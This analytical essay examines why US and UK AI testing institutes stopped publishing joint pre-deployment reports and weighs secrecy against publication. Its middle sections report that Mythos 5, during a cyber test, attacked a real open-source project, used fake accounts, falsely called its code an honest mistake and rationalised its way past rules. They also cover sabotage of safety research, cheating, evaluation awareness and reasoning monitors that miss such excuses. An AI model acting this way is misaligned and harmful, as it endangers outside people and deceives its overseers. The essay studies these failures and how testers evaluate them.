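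The centre was in a weak position to resist pressure. One director lasted only days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press put the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the year's figure at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models in July.

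The Associated Press also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad for the summer, when the centre published the two reports on Chinese models. It may have been accurate by November, and it fits what is known about reports on American models.

### The case for secrecy

No official seems to have publicly defended the instruction to CAISI. The Office of the National Cyber Director came closest in its October letter, which said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The office was defending the secrecy of the framework and related records, but the concern applies at least as strongly to detailed test results. An attacker could use them to learn which model is best for a particular job and where its safeguards are weak. If the model is unreleased, a foreign government could also learn whose weights are most worth stealing. Budd accepted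 part of this argument, warning in the same letter that adversaries might extract American technology.

The institutes had already found ways to limit this danger. In November 2024 they disguised the attacks they had used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and UK AISI withheld its biology findings. Many of CAISI's published scores also come from public benchmarks, which anyone with access to a released model can run, so keeping those scores secret protects little. Secrecy protects more when the government has an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, because an attacker has no other way to get the same information.

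The Kimi K3 assessment is hard to reconcile with a strict policy of keeping useful facts from attackers. The institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and that in one of ten attempts it took over a simulated company network without human help. They published these findings four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model free to download. They apparently judged that the warning would help defenders and buyers more than attackers. The same reasoning could apply to an American model. If the model is hosted, though, there is good reason to delay a report so that the developer can fix a weakness before the public hears of it.

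A second argument is that companies share more when they expect their information to stay private. The October letter contains a version of this argument, as a defense of withholding the names of trusted partners. Officials had derived those names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. According to NIST, CAISI's tests involve similarly sensitive access, since developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that expected an embarrassing report could withdraw.

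NIST does not argue that publication would end this access, and the evidence that it would is mixed. Anthropic gave the two governments deeper access in 2025, after they had published their criticism of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, so publication in 2024 did not end its cooperation. But the institutes published none of the later findings themselves, so Anthropic may have agreed to the deeper access because it expected the findings to stay private. CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview show that a result from a specially configured model can become public, but it is unknown whether Anthropic consented.

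Another risk is that developers will train their models to pass a known test, which UK AISI gave as its reason for keeping its methods confidential in 2024. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but the scores can still be published. CAISI has already published GLM-5.2's results on PortBench, its private test of rewriting software in another programming language, without releasing the tasks.

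### The case for publication

Budd's main argument was that open findings help later researchers and the many outside groups that test models, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Public results give these groups a common baseline. Without one, each developer chooses its own tests and settings, and buyers cannot easily compare developers' claims.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built, which was unlikely to have leaked into the model's training data. Readers could see Z.ai's claim, CAISI's result and why they differed. The US government has not published a dedicated report checking an American developer's claims about a new model since 2024.

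One reply is that other organisations can provide the baseline, since METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI all publish some of their work on American models. But they lack some of what the US government has, including classified knowledge about weapons, and the findings that depend on this knowledge are also the hardest to publish safely. Budd's argument is therefore strongest for software, general ability and much of cyber, and weakest for biological and chemical weapons, where outsiders have the least evidence.

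Arguing for openness, El-Mallawany told Marcus that secret terms and criteria, known only to a few powerful political and economic actors, are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and lead to avoidable mistakes. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) similarly argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release products.

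Allen's claim goes further than the executive order, which makes participation voluntary and rules out a licence. But the government had other ways to apply pressure. According to Transformer, the administration used export controls to block Mythos and Anthropic's related model Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the blocked models days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence. Outsiders could not judge whether the evidence justified the decision or whether officials had ignored the evidence.

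Companies that have not seen the review framework object to its secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours large developers, because they had read the rules and most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. The government could do this without publishing any test results, and could remove details that would help a developer keep a model just below the threshold.

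Outside checking matters for the testers as well as the companies. The 2024 reports gave readers enough detail to find weak comparisons in them, but only other officials can check an internal report. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in this field. Publication would make it easier to tell whether political pressure had changed such experts' findings, because readers could compare the findings with the published methods and with other groups' results.

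Publishing mainly about foreign competitors weakens that check. CAISI's reports on Chinese models have detailed methods sections and may be entirely accurate, but readers cannot tell whether the government holds American models to the same standard when it keeps its full findings on them private. The scores for American reference models help a little, but they don't show what problems CAISI found before those models went on sale or what their developers did about them.

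## UK reports on later Claude models, and a model the UK did not receive

In the year that the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, UK AISI published more about named Claude models than it had before, including at least five accounts of tests between April and October 2026. It had started in late 2025 with a study of how Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved. For that study, it built software that imitated a coding agent inside an AI company, so that the models would be less likely to detect that they were being tested.

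| Published in 2026 | Claude models | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 14 April | Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | Within a week of the model's announcement |
| 27 April | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Sabotage of safety research | Almost three weeks after Mythos Preview's announcement |
| 13 May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | Five weeks after the announcement |
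| 4 August | Mythos 5 | Actions outside the assigned task | Eight weeks after the model's release |
| 23 October | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | Causes of those actions | More than four months after Mythos 5's release |

### The spring reports on Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison discussed UK AISI's results in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026). UK AISI did not say when it received the model, so its testing may have begun before the announcement.

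The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which UK AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

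The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems. Its scores were still rising when it reached the spending limit, which suggests that an attacker with more to spend would get better results.

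The charts in this report also include results for the two 2025 models whose pre-deployment tests have no published report. According to the captions, UK AISI ran Claude Opus 4 on its easier capture-the-flag tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the company-network attack, ten times each. These results cover only cyberattacks, and they appeared almost 11 months after Opus 4's release and nearly 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The captions do not give the run dates or model versions, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the scores come from the pre-deployment tests.

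In May, UK AISI tested a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that the newer snapshot completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the April version, and the industrial attack in three of ten. Both versions had the same product name, but UK AISI made clear which version produced each result.

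In its April report on sabotage, UK AISI examined whether models would undermine AI safety research. It found no case of a model starting to do so unprompted. It then tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI warned that its methods were still in development and that models were getting better at recognising tests.

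Anthropic had little reason to object to the cyber results because, as Willison noted, they supported its claims about how good the model was at finding security flaws. The reports on the model's successor, Mythos 5, were much less welcome.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In late July, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models search them for a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, it gave them internet access and turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

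After failing to solve the challenge by the permitted routes, Mythos 5 turned to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. There it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a project whose maintainer, the person who approves changes, had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never approved it.

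UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) came out on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that no real-world harm resulted. It also acknowledged that its staff had misconfigured some of the instructions, which made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules, had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also acted outside the scope of the test in some runs with correct instructions.

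In its first public response, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely and said it looked forward to working with the institute, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic and the institute then shared findings, and a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts. The two organisations published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI was also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

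The British analysis concerns alignment, here meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that mistaken belief explained the attack.

When a model's record of its work on a task grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be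 in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it kept attacking in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they say their evidence about its cause is indirect. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept such excuses. Anthropic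 found that its own monitor of this kind would have missed a similar incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software.

### The disagreement over newer models

To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges and ran eight models through them. This is how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

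| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

In the summary of Mythos 5's system card, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, but in UK AISI's test Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. This does not make the summary dishonest, because UK AISI designed its test after the incident to look for this behaviour, and Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, which may have lowered its attack rate. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had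 no permitted solution.

Both organisations agree that the three Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they differ on the reason. In its September assessment of the incidents in its own tests, Anthropic attributed the improvement in reasoning to changes in training. This explanation had some experimental support, since adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

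UK AISI would not conclude that training had made the newer Claude models behave better, because they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Both rates were much lower than those of its successors. In the re-creation of the original incident, models that suspected such a test generally chose not to attack, so a newer model might behave well in the simulation and worse in a real task.

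The disagreement XenoSpectrum describes is partly one of emphasis. Anthropic offered its explanation as a hypothesis and warned against reading too much into simulated results. Both explanations could also be true, because extra alignment exercises might make a model more careful and also teach it to recognize them. Anthropic's experiment therefore does not settle the matter, and UK AISI could not settle it either because it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models.

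In Anthropic's own simulation of the Python incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 about 30%. UK AISI's figures for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 0.3% and 1%. The two tests used different tasks and counted different actions, but the gap is so large that no single rate is a good guide to how these models would behave elsewhere.

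Readers can follow this argument because both sides published their rates, methods and doubts. A one-line summary in a system card could have left the dispute out, and more detailed cards can leave similar gaps. In the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

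### Mythos 5.1 and the request from Washington

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that only American organisations had vetted the model and that Anthropic had never before bypassed the British institute. Outsiders cannot easily check the second claim because the British government does not normally confirm which models it has received.

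None of the parties gave a full explanation. Anthropic's launch post described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations", and said the company was working with the US government to widen access. That statement was about who could use the model, not who had tested it, but a restriction on foreign users could also have kept it from foreign testers. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, used the words "declined to submit", which imply that the company made the choice, and reported British fears that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

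On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then gave a different account, citing unnamed sources who said the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) relayed the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and added that neither company had answered a request for confirmation. The White House request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also reportedly helped to stop CAISI's publications. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model".

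If the official was right, the same policy would have applied to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic may have had less choice than the first stories suggested. But the reported request named only the later models, and it concerned the order of testing, so it did not necessarily rule out British tests before release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows that the institute tested OpenAI's model before its public release on 3 September, about the same week Mythos 5.1 came out. The Americans may have tested GPT-6 Astra first and left the British enough time, or they may have applied the policy inconsistently.

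The July incident and the responses to it could also have delayed British access to the model, which was built partly for cybersecurity. UK AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most of its evaluations only around 1 October. eWeek reported that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests too. On 31 August, Anthropic responded to the incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which included new conditions for outside groups that wanted to run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These measures would not have prevented all testing, because UK AISI had examined GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, with no connection to the real internet.

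By contrast, the public learned both that GPT-6 Astra had been tested and what the tests found. UK AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release, about as long as the institutes took to report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. It found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. So in the autumn of 2026, the British institute, at least, could still publish critical findings from pre-release testing of an American model.

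The public learned from journalists that the UK had not tested Mythos 5.1. Jones credits the Financial Times and quotes Anthropic's launch post, but does not cite the model's system card. A card that named only the American testers could have been accurate, but only readers who knew that the British institute usually took part could have noticed the omission.

UK AISI had access to both withheld Claude models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, by 23 October, when it published its results for them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the models with the cyber classifiers off and could read their full reasoning, so Anthropic must have given the institute special access. When that access began is not public. The results show that the UK had resumed testing new Claude models, at least after their release, but not that Anthropic had resumed providing them before release.

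## Possible reasons why no joint reports followed

Neither institute appears to have said publicly why the joint reports stopped, and neither ministers nor Anthropic seem to have commented on the missing reports on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The closest thing to an official reason is an answer Kanishka Narayan gave Parliament in January 2026, almost a year after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan cited "commercial and security sensitivities" for not saying which models UK AISI had received. Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026) records that Narayan gave the same refusal in March to a question about a model from xAI, so the answer was not specific to Anthropic.

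*Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, gave a similar reason on 13 November 2024. It said the institute could not release all results because they often contained sensitive material. The first joint report came out six days later, so sensitivity alone had not prevented publication.

Ilott and Leung also mentioned that UK AISI had already conducted "several joint testing exercises with the US government". The 2024 work produced only two joint reports on named models. If the other exercises resembled the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes were already leaving some joint tests unreported before 2025. But the phrase may also cover trial runs on models already on sale, which would make it weaker evidence of such a practice.

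### OpenAI's models after o1

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, between the releases of the two Claude models. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its system card that it had given both institutes early access. US AISI tested cyber and biological capabilities. UK AISI tested cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomy, and an early version of the safeguards.

OpenAI's o3 card gives none of the institutes' results, although it summarises what private testers found, including METR's finding that o3 had tried to cheat in roughly 1% of task attempts. OpenAI had also left the institutes' results out of its o1 card, so its own disclosure had hardly changed. The institutes published their o1 results themselves in a December 2024 report, but they published no such report on o3 in April 2025.

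No joint report on an OpenAI model followed the one on o1. The list of posts on UK AISI's website has no joint report on a named model between the o1 report of 18 December 2024 and the report of 23 July 2026 on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. UK AISI produced its 2026 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on its own.

Two rival companies each reported that both institutes tested their models in the first five months of 2025, but the institutes published no joint report on any of those models. This is evidence against a cause specific to Anthropic, such as a quarrel with the institutes or an embarrassing result for Claude. Each company could have had its own objection, but that would require a coincidence.

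A good explanation therefore has to apply to both institutes and to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has to fit the dates. The 2024 reports came out within a month of each model's release. On that schedule, a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have appeared by late March 2025 and one on Claude Opus 4 by late June.

### Staff losses and new priorities in Washington

US AISI's future was uncertain when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after taking office, though this did not abolish the institute. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left on 5 February, and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) said her departure left the institute's direction under Trump open. The head of NIST, Laurie Locascio, had already stepped down at the start of the year.

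On 19 February, five days before the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, and that the cuts would gut the US AI Safety Institute. The government had also left the institute's staff out of the international AI summit in Paris the week before. The institute was vulnerable to the cuts because the administration was targeting employees on probation, which usually lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff were still within that period, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

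Both stories describe planned cuts, and it is unclear how many testers eventually left. US AISI evidently kept enough people to take part in testing o3 and Opus 4 that spring. But someone senior also has to approve a report that criticises a named American product, and in late February neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head.

The administration's attitude is less clear. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at a confirmation hearing and supported a standards-based approach. NIST kept the 2024 report on Claude online and updated its summary on 20 March 2025, so officials were not trying to erase the earlier work. In June, however, Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" when he announced the institute's new name, and Mitchell quotes his promise that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". An institute with that task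 has less reason to publicise the weaknesses of American models. The announcement came during the month when a report on Opus 4 would have been due.

CAISI's later reports fit a change of priorities better than staff losses. If staff losses had been the cause, reports on American models should have resumed once the centre recovered. Instead, CAISI reported on Chinese models and used American ones only for comparison. The confusion in February may still be enough to explain the first missing report.

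The White House's reported instruction of June 2026 came too late to have caused either omission. It may still reflect a reluctance that some officials already had to tell the world what American models can do. But the officials were reportedly reacting to much more capable models, such as Claude Mythos. It is speculative to assume that officials had the same worries in early 2025, and no one has produced an earlier instruction.

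The main weakness of the American explanation is that it accounts for only one of the institutes. The US government could stop a joint report by withholding its share, but UK AISI was free to publish its own results, as US AISI had done with biology in 2024. Perhaps UK AISI did not want to expose a partner in difficulty. It also depended on American companies for access to models, and might have hesitated to criticise them on its own.

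### The British turn to security

Britain's change of mission matches the dates even more closely. On the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten days after the institute changed its name, Peter Kyle told Parliament that the benefits of AI depended on mitigating its risks, and called national security a key pillar of the government's plans (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Kyle wrote in a letter about the new remit, a copy of which the UK Parliament also holds, that the institute would focus on the most serious risks and leave work on bias and discrimination to others. He had also instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An institute that sees itself as part of the security community might reasonably write for ministers and officials first and the public later.

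The institute's own account of the year offers some support for this. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists ten achievements. The first is the Frontier AI Trends Report, which pools results without naming models, and another is a series of exercises and briefings with national security partners. The list does not include a report on any single model's pre-deployment tests.

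Still, the new remit removed nothing that the joint reports had covered. Those reports dealt with cyberattacks, biology, software and safeguards, and had no section on bias. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* shows that the institute was already withholding model names in its first results in May 2024, before the remit changed. In 2026, still named the AI Security Institute, it published detailed findings on Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement.

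A change of mission on the British side could explain why no joint report appeared, but it would not have stopped US AISI from publishing its half.

### Sensitive results

The institutes may have held back joint reports because both handle material that could help an attacker, though this would apply equally to OpenAI's models. This reason fits Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3, better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the concern grows with a model's abilities.

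The institutes were still working out the rules for disclosing findings. In October 2024, UK AISI wrote that it was developing its understanding of how to disclose findings to a developer when they might relate to national security. If it was unsure what it could tell the developer, deciding what to publish was harder.

Sensitivity would explain omissions from a report better than the lack of one. The institutes published both 2024 reports without UK AISI's biology findings, which it had withheld. Classified expertise did not prevent publication either, since the o1 report came out even though the National Security Agency had helped with the American cyber tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the institutes could have published scores from public benchmarks and left out anything about weapons.

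OpenAI's models also give reason to doubt that dangerous results were the main obstacle. OpenAI determined that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, so under that explanation they should have been among the easier models to report on. The institutes might have disagreed with OpenAI's assessment, but there is no public sign that they did.

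Narayan's reference to security sensitivities is consistent with this explanation. It would also be consistent with almost any decision not to publish.

### Company confidentiality or a veto

The best evidence that a company can control publication comes from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI in a survey what outside testers could publish. OpenAI answered that they could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, but that pre-release results were "under NDA / require prior approval". OpenAI also kept the final say over what went into its system cards.

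In the same answers, OpenAI named both institutes among its outside testers. It did not say whether governments had the same terms as private groups, so the institutes may have negotiated better ones. Anthropic's terms may also differ. But if both companies required approval, either could have kept both institutes from publishing.

UK AISI takes commercial secrecy seriously. It gives a code name to each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise, and restricts information to lists of named staff. These arrangements concern leaks rather than publication, but staff who work this way probably would not publish over a company's objection, even if a contract allowed it.

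US AISI had signed agreements with both companies by August 2024, before either joint report, so any right of approval in those agreements did not prevent publication that year. A veto could explain the lack of joint reports in 2025 only if the companies had become less willing to give permission. One possible reason is that the November report found that testers could routinely get around Claude's safeguards. Refusing may also have become easier under a new administration less interested in AI safety. There is no direct evidence of a refusal, though.

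Both companies also accepted published criticism from private testers that spring. METR published its own report on o3, which described the model's cheating, and Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Opus 4. A government's criticism carries more weight with customers and legislators, so a company might tolerate criticism from private testers but resist it from a government.

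Under OpenAI's terms, the institutes could have avoided a veto by repeating the less sensitive tests on the public version of o3 and publishing those results without asking permission. If Anthropic's terms were similar, they could have done the same with Claude. Confidentiality may explain why they did not publish the pre-release results, but not why they published no results from the public version instead.

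The updated American agreements came too late to explain the absence of joint reports. According to Axios, they reflect the commerce secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan, which dates from July 2025, after both Claude releases.

### The work of writing a report

A joint report takes a lot of work, and testing time was already short. OpenAI said the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester lasted more than two weeks. UK AISI estimated in October 2024 that a quick round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most intensive tests took several weeks. An overworked team could easily prioritize advising the company before release over informing the public afterwards.

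This would affect both institutes and both companies, and the threatened cuts in Washington make it more plausible for early 2025. However, the release schedule had barely changed. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which both got reports, were released 44 days apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were 51 days apart, and Opus 4 followed about five weeks later.

To save time during testing, UK AISI staff also wrote and approved draft reports before they began setting up a model. The drafts included the methods and the kind of headline statements staff expected to make. They were not necessarily meant for publication, but they would have reduced the work needed for a public version. The institute was also publishing other work, with nine posts on its website from February through May 2025 on subjects such as safeguards, AI control and self-replication.

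A lack of time would more likely have led to late or short reports than to none. The institutes could have posted a two-page summary in the summer of 2025.

A more persuasive version of this explanation is that the institutes had found a better use for their staff. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in a continuing programme not tied to any one launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In July, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

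OpenAI argued that ongoing work of this kind can be more valuable than one-off tests before a release. Such work is poorly suited to a joint report because it does not focus on a single model and has no obvious finishing date, and publishing a description too early would help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI described the work in posts when it became public that September, and UK AISI and NIST both directed readers to those posts.

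The institutes may have moved from publishing snapshots of models to fixing safeguards and letting developers report the work. That would explain the lack of a joint report quite well for Opus 4, but less well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since the OpenAI programme began in May and Anthropic has not said when its equivalent started.

### The fear of certifying a model

UK AISI has worried from the start that people would read its tests as a seal of approval. Its first testing policy included a disclaimer about this. In October 2024, UK AISI said the science was too new for certification, and in November Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests were "not 'government safety certificates'".

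The same concern could have kept the US testers from publishing, and would apply to any company. It may have been stronger for Opus 4, because Anthropic had just made its first ASL-3 decision and readers would have looked in a government report for a judgment on whether the new safeguards were good enough.

The worry that readers would mistake testing for approval was not new in 2025, though. The institutes had addressed it in both joint reports by adding warnings. Staying silent did not solve the problem either, because Anthropic still disclosed in its system cards that two governments had tested the models, without the institutes' warnings. Readers could mistake that for approval more easily than 50 pages of caveats and failed safeguards.

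### How the explanations compare

The table sets the six explanations against what happened, in order of how well they fit.

| Explanation | Both institutes? | OpenAI's models too? | February 2025? | May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | No joint report, and no separate one from either | No report on o3 or o4-mini | No report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No report on Claude Opus 4 |
| US priorities, staff and leadership | US directly, UK only indirectly | Yes | Strong fit | Good fit, mainly through priorities |
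| Company confidentiality or veto | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI's account of its terms | Only if companies had become less willing | Same |
| Work of writing reports | Yes | Yes | Fair fit, because of US staffing | Fair fit, as work moved to safeguards |
| Sensitive content | Yes, but only for some subjects | Yes, though OpenAI rated both models below "High" | Weak fit | Better fit |
| UK turn to security | UK only | Yes | Strong fit | Good fit |
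| Fear of certification | Yes | Yes | Nothing had changed | Slightly better fit |

The American explanation ranks first because it alone involves a large, documented change just before the first missing report and also fits the later record. The timing of Britain's new mission fits equally well, but that explanation ranks low because the institute was reticent before the change and published more about named models after it. Confidentiality and workload are close, and I would not put much weight on their order, since a single leaked contract could reverse it.

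One combination of these causes explains the whole record better than any of the six alone. Publishing a joint report took effort from two governments and probably the company's consent, and UK AISI's policy promised only a selection of results. Normally, then, no report would appear unless somebody pushed for one, as somebody evidently did in late 2024. Both reports came out between Trump's election and inauguration, when US AISI had an uncertain future and a good reason to show what it could do. By the end of February, its director had left and its staff were expecting dismissal. Without an American partner pressing for publication, UK AISI could have returned to its usual practice.

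This account is a reconstruction that no document confirms. Drafts of the reports would probably be the most useful evidence. If UK AISI followed its stated procedure, it had at least a partial draft for each Claude model before testing began. A finished draft with a company's objections marked on it would suggest that the company blocked publication, while a draft missing only the US section would suggest that the US government was the reason no joint report appeared.

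## What an outsider can and cannot conclude

Outsiders have to rely mainly on about 170 words in two system cards to learn what the institutes found. The table sorts possible conclusions by how well Anthropic's wording supports them.

| Conclusion | Support in the cards |
|---|---|
| Both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 before release | Anthropic states it |
| The tests covered CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy | Anthropic states it |
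| The institutes received the capabilities report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would receive the one on Opus 4 | Anthropic states it |
| No finding by an institute stopped either release | Weak |
| Either model passed the tests | None |
| The institutes agreed with the ASL determinations | None |
| The institutes had deep access to the models | None |
| The institutes tested Claude Sonnet 4 | None |

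### How far the wording goes

Anthropic's statements that the tests took place are credible, even though the company benefits from them, because the two governments it named could have contradicted it. When Anthropic made a similar statement about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the institutes confirmed it within a month by publishing their report.

Anthropic repeated the claim to Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI companies on openness. The center's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the two institutes were its only government partners with early access to Claude 4. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has also tested Claude models since 2024, so either it tested Claude 4 only after the release or Anthropic did not count it.

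The releases are weak evidence about what the institutes found. Anthropic released both models, so no finding permanently blocked either one. But a finding could have delayed a release, ruled out an earlier candidate or led to a fix, and an outsider couldn't tell from the release alone.

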